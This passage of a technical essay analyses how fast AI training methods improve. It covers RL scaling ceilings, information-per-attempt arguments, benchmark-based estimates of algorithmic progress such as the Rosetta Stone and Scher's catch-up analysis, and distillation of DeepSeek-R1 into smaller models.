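The predicted ceiling depends heavily on the type of curve used. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem when fitted to the same 50,000 GPU-hours. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered its predicted ceiling to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 with or without those hours, and the actual run levelled off near 0.65.

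### Why a higher ceiling has no constant gain

Suppose that an old RL method has a ceiling of 60% and a new one has a ceiling of 70%. Both start from zero, with a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1. The equation then gives the compute each needs:

| Pass rate | GPU-hours, old method | GPU-hours, new method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,000 | 750 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2 |
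| 59% | 59,000 | 5,400 | 11 |
| 60% | Never reached | 6,000 | None |
| 65% | Never reached | 13,000 | None |

Comparing the methods at a pass rate of 50% gives a gain of 2, and comparing them at 59% gives 11. At 60% and above, the gain has no finite value because the old method can't reach those pass rates with any amount of RL compute. The gain of transformers over LSTMs also grows with scale, but on the fitted curves it is always finite, since an LSTM with enough compute can reach any loss that a transformer can.

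The gain can also start below 1. ScaleRL with the large batch has a higher ceiling than with the normal batch, but its midpoint is about 10,900 GPU-hours instead of 2,500. If both start from a pass rate of 0.3, the fitted curves imply that reaching 0.5 takes about 3,500 GPU-hours with the normal batch and 13,200 with the large one. At that target, the large batch has a gain of only 0.26. Yet it reaches 0.62 after about 49,000 GPU-hours, and the normal batch never does. A developer who could afford only a short test would choose the wrong setting. (The ceilings differ by 0.035, not far above the noise, so the exact crossing point is uncertain.)

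These ceilings apply to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. The result for Scout suggests that a developer with the old method could get past 60% by pre-training a larger model first. Counting that extra pre-training would make the ratio finite again, but the ratio would then depend on how much a larger base model helps, so it would no longer measure RL alone.

ScaleRL outperformed recipes that DeepSeek, MiniMax and others had published earlier in 2025, mostly by combining existing techniques. The paper's comparisons are hard to turn into an annual rate because the compute ratio between any two recipes depends on the pass rate chosen. The DeepSeek recipe also became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours of training, so adding compute beyond that point would not reliably improve it.

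### Studies that found no ceiling

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reached a different conclusion about the curve. They ran RL on 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. They measured the failure rate L, which is 1 minus the pass rate, and fitted

log L = −k · log C + E

where k is the learning efficiency and E is a constant for each model size. Values fitted to the smaller models predicted the progress of the 72-billion-parameter model well, and the same form of equation fitted Meta's Llama 3 models.

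This curve has no ceiling below a perfect score. As with the pre-training curves, a new method's gain would be constant if the method left k unchanged and would grow with compute if the method raised k. Tan and colleagues didn't compare methods in this way. They found that k rises with model size, but only slowly beyond 32 billion parameters.

The two results may be compatible, because a curve can look like a power law for a long time before it flattens. Tan and colleagues' runs used at most about 10^20 FLOP, probably far less than the longest run by Khatri and colleagues. The failed prediction that a model would solve every problem came from extrapolating such a curve. For large RL budgets, the S-shaped curve is better supported.

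How well results extrapolate also depends on the choice of score. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small game-playing networks instead of language models. The average game score didn't extrapolate well to larger runs, so they compared every pair of trained agents on the same set of game levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the trend held for runs up to 100 times larger than those used to fit it.

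In one game, Starpilot, each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 Elo points, or 73 points per doubling. A new method that added 73 points at every scale would therefore be equivalent to doubling compute, a constant gain of 2. Elo ratings have no upper limit, so they allow a constant gain where a pass rate might not. But Zheng and colleagues tested only one RL algorithm, so they didn't measure such a gain. In the other game, Craftax, the best model size didn't grow steadily with compute, and they argue that predictable scaling shouldn't be expected in every RL environment.

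There is still little evidence on how RL improvements for language models change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues say RL might bring further scale-dependent gains, citing Forethought's commentary. But that commentary draws on Gundlach and colleagues' own pre-training experiments, so it adds no separate evidence about RL.

### One bit per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord argues that RL is a very inefficient way to learn. He compares how much information a model can receive from each token it processes.

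In pre-training, a model learns from every token. It can learn at most about 16 bits from each one, because that is roughly what it takes to pick one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000. Once the model can predict most text fairly well, the next token is less surprising, and Ord estimates that it carries about 3 bits.

In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns only at the end whether the whole attempt succeeded, which gives it at most 1 bit of information. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or about 30,000 times less than in pre-training. Ord thinks long software tasks may take a million tokens per attempt, which would make the gap about 3 million times. He gives the overall range as 1,000 to 1,000,000 times.

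A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information on average, and it carries that much only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is about 0.22 bits at a success rate of 3.5% and about 0.05 bits at 0.5%.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with success rates like these, rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably after a slow start. A smaller model that produced it about 0.5% of the time never learned.

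However, they found that models could learn behaviour they almost never showed at first if the reward gave partial credit, such as for text close to the quotation. Ord acknowledges that partial credit can deliver more than 1 bit per attempt, but doubts that a model could use more than a few bits. Partial credit is easy to award when researchers know the exact text they want, but much harder for a long software project, where a half-finished program may or may not be on the right track.

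Ord raises other objections himself. His numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and in both kinds of training it may actually learn much less. Some information is also more valuable. Whether a proof is correct matters a great deal to a model learning to write proofs, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website matters very little. He suspects that the shortage will mainly make models narrower, so that they do very well on the tasks developers chose for RL and improve less on others.

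A fixed shortage of information also can't explain diminishing returns. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as some richer kind of training, its curve would lie further to the right but be just as steep. It would be flatter only if each unit of compute delivered less information as training went on. That can happen when attempts get longer, but Ord's ratio doesn't show how quickly the information per unit of compute falls.

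### Ten thousand times the compute

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates returns more directly from charts that OpenAI published for o1. On a competition mathematics test, using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord takes the RL line to be half as steep as the inference line, so matching the rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later OpenAI chart that includes o3 is consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

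Ord then makes a rougher estimate of how much RL compute would match the gain from one GPT generation, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used about 100 times as much pre-training compute. Earlier work suggests that this gain is worth about 1,000 times as much inference compute, or three tenfold increases. Doubling that to six tenfold increases for RL gives a million times as much RL compute. Ord concludes that RL was good value while it was a tiny part of training, and that developers can't afford many more increases of that kind.

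These estimates describe the return on spending more with roughly the same methods. They don't measure how quickly the methods improve, and an inefficient method may leave more room for improvement. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes a similar objection, noting that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts and that Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the cost. Epoch AI thinks RL has probably become much more efficient since then, largely through better and more varied training tasks. Khatri and colleagues couldn't have measured that source of progress in their main comparisons, because they kept the training problems the same.

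Epoch AI also notes that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek's recipe. If a new method doubled the slope in Ord's example, a 100-fold increase in RL compute would have the same effect as a 10,000-fold increase with the old method. The improvement would be equivalent to 100 times more compute for a developer planning a 100-fold increase, but only about 10 times more for one planning a tenfold increase. But Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than OpenAI did for o1 and o3, and nobody outside the largest companies knows whether those companies' RL methods have improved nearly as much.

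## Estimates that take whole models and give one rate

Two estimates from December 2025 use finished models, so they don't need separate rates for post-training and RL. They compare benchmark scores with training compute and release dates to get one annual rate for everything that changed between the models, from data filtering to reasoning training. One estimate is about 6 times a year, and the other is 16 or 60 times, depending on how its author averages the results.

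### A common scale for 38 benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two. GPT-2 would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while recent models find the tests of GPT-2's day too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. It fits the equation

score = σ(α · (C − D))

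to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ keeps every score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test are still comparable, because other models took both of their tests.

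On this scale the first GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o has 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best available model improved by about 0.55 a year.

### Six times a year, from twelve Llama models

The paper then relates capability to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

The slope k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Raising b shifts the line left.

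Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share the same methods and data. The paper found enough such models in only three families, Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability.

With k fixed, b is whatever remains of a model's capability after subtracting k · ln F. The paper calculated it for the models that set a new record when they came out, leaving out distilled ones, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

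exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

If training compute grows at its historical rate of 4.2 times a year, the slope implies that it adds 0.24 a year. Better methods add another 0.30, which brings the total close to the observed 0.55. Some agreement is guaranteed because b is a remainder. On these numbers, slightly more than half of recent progress came from better methods and data.

The weak point is k. Using the slope of one family at a time gives very different rates:

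| Family | Slope k | Annual gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

A lower slope means extra compute achieved less, so more of the improvement is attributed to methods. The paper gives an overall range of 1 to 50. Its authors were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Without that result, the estimate would be 4 or 5.

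All twelve models also come from Meta. The calculation applies their slope to OpenAI, Google and xAI, and outsiders can't check whether those companies get the same return on compute.

The paper infers that capability would still rise by about 0.3 a year if training compute stopped growing. This inference depends on the assumption of parallel lines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme alternative in which better methods help only as long as compute keeps growing to match them, so capability would stagnate soon after compute did. The Rosetta Stone data can't show which is right, because they contain too few leading models trained at very different scales.

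### Other calculations from the same data

The paper also tried several other ways of calculating the rate:

| Calculation | Annual gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama slope, models that set capability records | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Llama slope, models with the highest b so far | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| Fall in compute within narrow bands of capability | 10 (median) | 2 to 400 |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
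| Slope from all models at once, capability records | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |

Including distilled models in the main calculation changes the 6 to about 5.

The regression that gives 20 estimates the effects of compute and time together, but newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so the two effects are hard to separate. The calculation that gives 2.7 fits one line to models of all ages and uses its slope as the effect of compute. That slope also includes the effect of better methods, so it is too steep and the estimate is too low. These two simple methods give answers that differ about sevenfold, which is a good reason to prefer a slope from models with the same recipe, even if there are only twelve of them.

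The calculation that gives 10 takes a narrow band of capability, finds the first model in it, and then looks for later models in the band that used less compute than any before them, so it needs no slope. With so few models, chance differences in release dates can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that is a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times. The paper describes this method as less reliable and puts it in an appendix.

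### Scher's lines through the cheapest models

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, made a version of the same method his main one in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He argued that too little data is a poor reason to reject the method when the preferred alternative gets its slope from twelve models.

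Scher measured catch-up progress. He took Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by a testing company. For each score of 5, 10, 15 and so on, he found the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He drew a line through those models, and its slope is the annual fall in the compute needed to reach that score.

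| Minimum score | Models on the line | Annual fall in compute | Weight in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70 | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210 | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17 | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26 | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000 | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The median is 16 times a year. Scher also averaged the logarithms using his own weights, with zero weight for lines with only two models. This weighted mean is 57 times a year, which he rounds to 60. The upper figure in the range that *The Closing Window* quotes comes from this mean.

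The median is the better summary of Scher's data because the weighted mean depends heavily on the line for a score of 45. Dropping that line reduces the mean from 57 to about 25, while the median stays at 16. The line's 30,000-fold annual gain isn't credible, and Scher explains how such a figure could arise. The line begins with Grok 3 in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same range of scores about a week later, probably with far less compute, but training had not become ten times as efficient in that week.

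Scher's final estimate of catch-up progress, which also takes other evidence into account, is about 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

### One pair of Qwen models

As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The newer Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Training it took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one-eleventh as much, and it scored higher in its reasoning mode.

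The pair's 11-fold fall in seven and a half months is equivalent to a fall of about 46 times a year. This is consistent with the faster estimate of 57 times a year, at which the same fall would take 7.1 months.

Longer answers may not explain much of that, because the two base models, before any post-training, also performed about equally well on a different set of benchmarks. The newer model did write about 7 times as many tokens to complete the index's tests, but it uses so few parameters per token that it probably still needed less than a third of the older model's inference compute. Running the tests nevertheless cost more with the newer model, about $38 compared with $3.40 by Scher's estimate, because providers charged similar prices per token.

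This is good evidence that a fall of this size can happen within a year, but weak evidence for a typical rate, because Scher chose two models that were close to the most efficient of their time. The figure of 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP also leaves out the compute used to generate Qwen3's synthetic training text.

### The argument over outliers and inference compute

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that Scher's result came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The developers of those two models are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with very large amounts of compute, so later models could easily match them with less. When Scher removed both models, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, although he thought the drop in the mean was large for removing two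 models.

He also suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with models like Grok and Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini. This would be more informative, but the companies behind the second group rarely disclose their training compute, so the second rate is hard to measure and Scher's data leave out many of their models. OpenAI's o1, for example, probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute. If so, the line for that level starts too high and falls too steeply.

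Shah gave further reasons to think the estimate is too high. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and more test questions leak into training data over time. Scher accepted both points as important limitations. His index also includes many tests of agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a long task. Hardly anyone trained models for this in 2023, so older models may look worse on the index than they were at the tasks people cared about then.

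Scher and Shah disagreed about reasoning models. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting, and at first saw no more reason to exclude reasoning training than to exclude the transformer. Shah replied that catch-up progress is supposed to measure the cost of a capability, and that training compute is no longer a good proxy for that cost if a model also needs a lot of inference compute to reach its score.

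Scher answered that inference is cheap compared with the harm a dangerous model could do, and cited a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah thought most models are still far from that dangerous, and that cost matters for useful work. Scher's approach makes sense for a government that wants to know who could train a dangerous model, but it is less suitable for predicting when a capability will be cheap enough for ordinary use.

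Shah nevertheless agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up progress.

### A forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, used an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 65.9 on the index. Scher also predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least compute used by any model scoring 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall. The 80% interval ran from 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, a 200-fold fall, to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a 2-fold fall.

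Shah forecast 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a roughly 13-fold fall, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. The two forecasts are close despite their argument, so the outcome would probably not have shown who was right. Shah also expected this target to fall faster than what he considers real catch-up progress.

The published scores can't settle either forecast, because a score of 65 no longer means the same thing. VentureBeat reported that when version 4.0 of the index replaced the one Scher had used, the top models scored 50 or below, compared with 73 before. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced harder agentic tests and changed the weights. In early August, Claude Opus 5 led the index with 63. Artificial Analysis revised the index twice more in September and gave the newer Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 53 on version 4.3. On a literal reading, no model of any size met the target on the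 deadline.

Later versions don't help. According to Globaia, which had used the index to chart progress since 2023, version 5 re-scored only the newest models.

Qwen 3.8 27B is an obvious candidate for matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp cheaply. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, noted in August that it scored 52, one point behind models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. That would probably be above 65 on the old version, though changes to the tests make this uncertain.

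The model's training compute is a bigger problem for the forecast. If the model uses all 27 billion parameters for every token, as its name suggests, 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough for only about 1.2 trillion tokens of training text. Even the top of Scher's interval would be enough for fewer than 12 trillion. Training on 18 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did with Qwen2.5-72B, would take about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used. A mixture-of-experts model is more likely to meet the forecast. A successor to Qwen3-30B-A3B trained with the same compute would fall within the interval if it reached the old 65.

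Someone could still resolve Scher's forecast by running the index's ten old tests on small models released before the deadline and estimating the models' training compute. A comparison on Epoch AI's capabilities index would be easier and would test the underlying rate, but it wouldn't resolve the forecast.

### RL compute that the estimates leave out

Both estimates count mostly pre-training compute but use the scores of models that have been through post-training. This caused little error when post-training used about 1% of the compute. Scher thinks post-training compute was below 10% of pre-training compute for the vast majority of the models he analyzed, with Grok 4 as an exception. The error grows as developers use more compute for RL.

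Suppose an older model used 10 units of compute for pre-training and 0.5 for RL, and a newer model with the same score used 1 unit for each. Counting pre-training alone gives a tenfold fall. The full totals are 10.5 and 2, a fall of 5.25 times. In general, if r is the ratio of RL compute to pre-training compute, the estimate is too high by a factor of

(1 + r_new) / (1 + r_old)

The factor is 1.9 in this example. If the shift took two years, it would multiply each year's estimated rate by nearly 1.4, so an estimate of 6 should have been about 4.4 and an estimate of 16 about 12. This error is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it would become much larger if developers kept adding RL to the same amount of pre-training.

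The bias disappears if the ratio stops changing, and it can reverse for catch-up progress. If the first model to reach a score used a lot of RL and later models that matched it used little, perhaps because they learned from its outputs, the true fall in compute is larger than the measured one.

Adding the missing FLOP would fix only part of the problem, because more RL can raise scores while hardly changing total compute, as in Ord's illustration. The Rosetta Stone equation includes that improvement in b. Such gains could be a substantial share of recent progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best score among models without reasoning has risen by 6. New training methods, more RL compute and longer answers all contribute to the difference. Some of it may also come from developers putting less effort into models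 that don't reason.

### What the prices show

*The Price of Progress* avoids some of these problems by measuring what it costs to run a model. Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT multiplied the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, so longer answers raise the cost. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025.

They then estimated how fast the price of a fixed score fell, using models that had improved on earlier ones in either price or performance. To separate better methods from other causes, they looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition among hosts should keep prices close to the cost of running them. For these models, the price fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on the science test GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on competition mathematics. Dividing by about 1.4 to account for cheaper hardware leaves 3.2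 (90% interval roughly 1.5 to 6.8) and 3.3 (roughly 1.4 to 7.9), which gives the paper's estimate of about 3 times a year.

The result depends heavily on which models the paper includes. With all open-weight models included, the adjusted rate is 1.9 on the mathematics test and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond, where a figure below 1 means the models became less efficient. The paper's explanation is that developers also optimise for speed and for abilities these tests don't measure. The rate also varies with performance. Before any adjustment, prices fell by a factor of about 31 a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, but by a factor of only 1.7 for the lowest.

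The paper also supports Shah's point about inference. Among the same selected models, holding the cost of running each test constant roughly halves the rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond and reduces it by less than a fifth on mathematics and software engineering.

This rate of 3 isn't directly comparable with the estimates for training. Suppose a better method lets a developer match last year's model with a third of the parameters. Each token takes a third of the compute to generate. If the developer keeps the same ratio of text to parameters, the smaller model also needs only a third of the text, so training compute falls ninefold. The saving in training is smaller if the developer uses extra text, as Meta did with Llama 2 7B. A threefold annual fall in the cost of inference is therefore compatible with quite different rates for training. Scher treats the rate of 3 as a small reason to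 lower his estimate.

### Anson Ho's judgement and a later average

Anson Ho, lead author on both the 2024 pre-training estimate and the Rosetta Stone paper, gave his best guess in his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Counting all training compute, including post-training, he puts software progress at around 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

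Besides the agreement between different methods, Ho cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025. It used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scores far higher on the MMLU exam. He infers a gain of 2 to 5 times a year from the relationship between compute and scores in OpenAI's other non-reasoning models.

That example points to a rate below 10, as does the Rosetta Stone result without Llama 3.1. Scher's median is above 10, but it measures catch-up and is probably too high because of benchmark tuning and uncounted RL. For frontier progress, I put more weight on the lower half of Ho's interval.

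A more recent average, from Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is lower still, at about 2.5 times a year (range 1.5 to 7.5). Tadepalli wanted a rate for inference efficiency because it determines how many AI researchers a company could run on a fixed stock of chips. He gave half the weight to the threefold rate from *The Price of Progress* and divided the rest equally among the pre-training estimate, a rate for image recognition, and the part of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' pre-training experiments that doesn't depend on scale.

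The scale-independent part is only about 1.1 times a year, and leaving it out would raise the average to about 3. In Tadepalli's model, AI research can accelerate without more chips or people only if efficiency grows faster than the research workforce, which he estimates grows about 2.4 times a year. His estimate for efficiency is barely higher, at 2.5 times a year. He calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether such an acceleration occurs, more than knowing all his other inputs together.

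## Distillation, worked through with DeepSeek-R1

Qwen3-30B-A3B, the lower-compute model in Scher's comparison, got part of its post-training from a larger Qwen3 model. Scher didn't count the compute Alibaba used to train that larger model. DeepSeek has published more detail about a similar case. In January 2025, it released the reasoning model R1 together with six smaller models it had trained on R1's answers.

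R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek made it from DeepSeek-V3-Base through several rounds of fine-tuning and RL. For the students, it used open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

### From the teacher's answers to a trained student

To make training data for the students, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025, *DeepSeek-R1*) collected problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, and had an intermediate version of R1 write several answers to each, including its reasoning. They kept only the correct answers. A program checked each answer where it could, and otherwise DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer. They also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read.

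This left about 600,000 examples. The team added about 200,000 on writing, translation, factual questions and other subjects, some reused from the training of DeepSeek-V3. The whole set is about 4.3 billion tokens.

They then fine-tuned each student to predict the teacher's answers token by token, going through all 800,000 examples two or three times. The team did not train the students with RL afterwards, although it thinks RL could have improved them substantially.

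Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. If Alibaba pre-trained that model on 18 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen2.5-72B, the pre-training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and distillation added less than 0.1% to that.

### Text or token probabilities

DeepSeek's students learned from text alone. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), points out that distillation originally meant training on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. (A footnote in his essay describes the R1 students as having had these probabilities, but Guo and colleagues describe only fine-tuning on text.)

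Suppose that at one point in a solution the teacher assigns a probability of 70% to "factor", 25% to "expand" and 5% to everything else. The text contains only the token that was sampled, perhaps "factor". A student trained on the probabilities also learns that "expand" was a reasonable alternative.

Training on probabilities reduces the difference between the two models' predictions, which developers usually measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

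D = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. D is zero when the two distributions are identical. Some methods swap p and q.

Alibaba used both kinds of training for its smaller models, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The student first learned from text written by larger Qwen3 models. In the second phase, called on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's at each token. This can correct mistakes that the student makes but that may never appear in the teacher's answers. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for a later family of models that also handle images.

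### Scores by student size

The R1 students' scores, in per cent, fall with size, but much faster on some tests than on others:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
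| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

AIME is a mathematics competition for strong American school students, MATH-500 is a set of easier competition problems, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems. Between the 32-billion-parameter and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student models, the score drops by 10 points on MATH-500 and by 44 on AIME. The smallest student model still beats GPT-4o's 9.3% on AIME, but it falls far short of GPT-4o's 49.9% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

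In the comparison by size, the two smallest Qwen students probably have an advantage in mathematics, because DeepSeek started them from versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in the subject. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter students started from general versions.

Extra inference compute can make up for some of the loss. When the 7-billion-parameter student answers each AIME question 64 times and submits its most common answer, it scores 83.3%, the same as the 32-billion student using this method. The 1.5-billion student reaches only 52.7%.

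### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the 32-billion-parameter model could have learned as much without a teacher. They ran RL on its base model for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or over 5 million in total.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
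| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model did better on every test, by up to 26 points. This result applies to only one RL recipe, though, and a better recipe could produce a stronger model of this size. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with the same number of parameters, scored 79.5% on AIME 2024, higher than the distilled model's score.

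Alibaba made a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B. RL brought the model to 67.6% on AIME 2024 in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation brought it to 74.4% in 1,800. The tenfold difference in compute understates distillation's advantage on this test, because RL would have needed even more to reach 74.4%, if it could reach it at all.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the difference with an argument like Ord's about how little information a pass-or-fail reward carries. A teacher's probabilities give the model information at every token, so the total grows with the length of the answer. The guide also cites comparisons in which OPSD, a related distillation method, needed 7 to 10 times fewer training steps than the RL method GRPO. It puts the reduction in compute higher, at 50 to 100 times, because the distillation runs also used shorter texts and smaller batches.

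These savings apply to post-training, which is a small part of the compute used to train a model like Qwen3-8B. Alibaba pre-trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 8 billion parameters. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a good sustained rate for an Nvidia H100, that is about 1.2 million GPU-hours. Saving 16,000 GPU-hours in post-training cuts the total by a little over 1%.

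### How much pre-training distillation can replace

The saving is much larger if distillation lets a small model replace a big one. Ho estimated this using the R1 students, which needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond and several orders of magnitude less on MATH.

Alibaba's scores for its ordinary Qwen2.5 models, which don't write long chains of reasoning, show the same pattern. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 83.6% on MATH-500, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student matched it with 48 times fewer parameters. On GPQA Diamond, the student scored 33.8%, between the ordinary 3-billion (30.3%) and 7-billion (36.4%) models. If all these models trained on the same amount of text, the student used about 48 times less pre-training compute than an ordinary model with the same MATH-500 score, and two to five times less than one with the same GPQA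 Diamond score.

The MATH figure is so large partly because ordinary models had stopped improving with size. The versions with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters all scored between 83% and 85%, so a modest improvement is equivalent to an enormous increase in size. The students also write much longer answers, so some of the compute saved in pre-training goes into answering questions. DeepSeek's mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, while GPT-4o used about 700 per problem on a set of recent competition questions.

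Ho expects a much smaller saving for a model that has to keep its teacher's abilities across a broad range of tasks. He is suspicious of the large difference between MATH and GPQA, and suggests that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks. Alibaba's tests of the 32-billion R1 student support him:

| Test | R1 | 32-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 49.6 |
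| LiveBench (a mixture of tasks) | 71.6 | 45.6 |
| Arena-Hard (answers to user requests) | 92.3 | 60.8 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 85.5 | 55.0 |

The student comes close to R1 on AIME 2024 but falls 20 points behind on the 2025 competition, which took place after DeepSeek released both models. The gaps on LiveBench and creative writing are even larger.

Some of the gap comes from a final round of RL that R1 received and the student did not. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the same 800,000 examples as the student, then gave it a round of RL that also rewarded helpful answers. That round raised its Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3, a gain equal to about half the gap between R1 and the student. A student given the same final round might have fallen less far behind R1.

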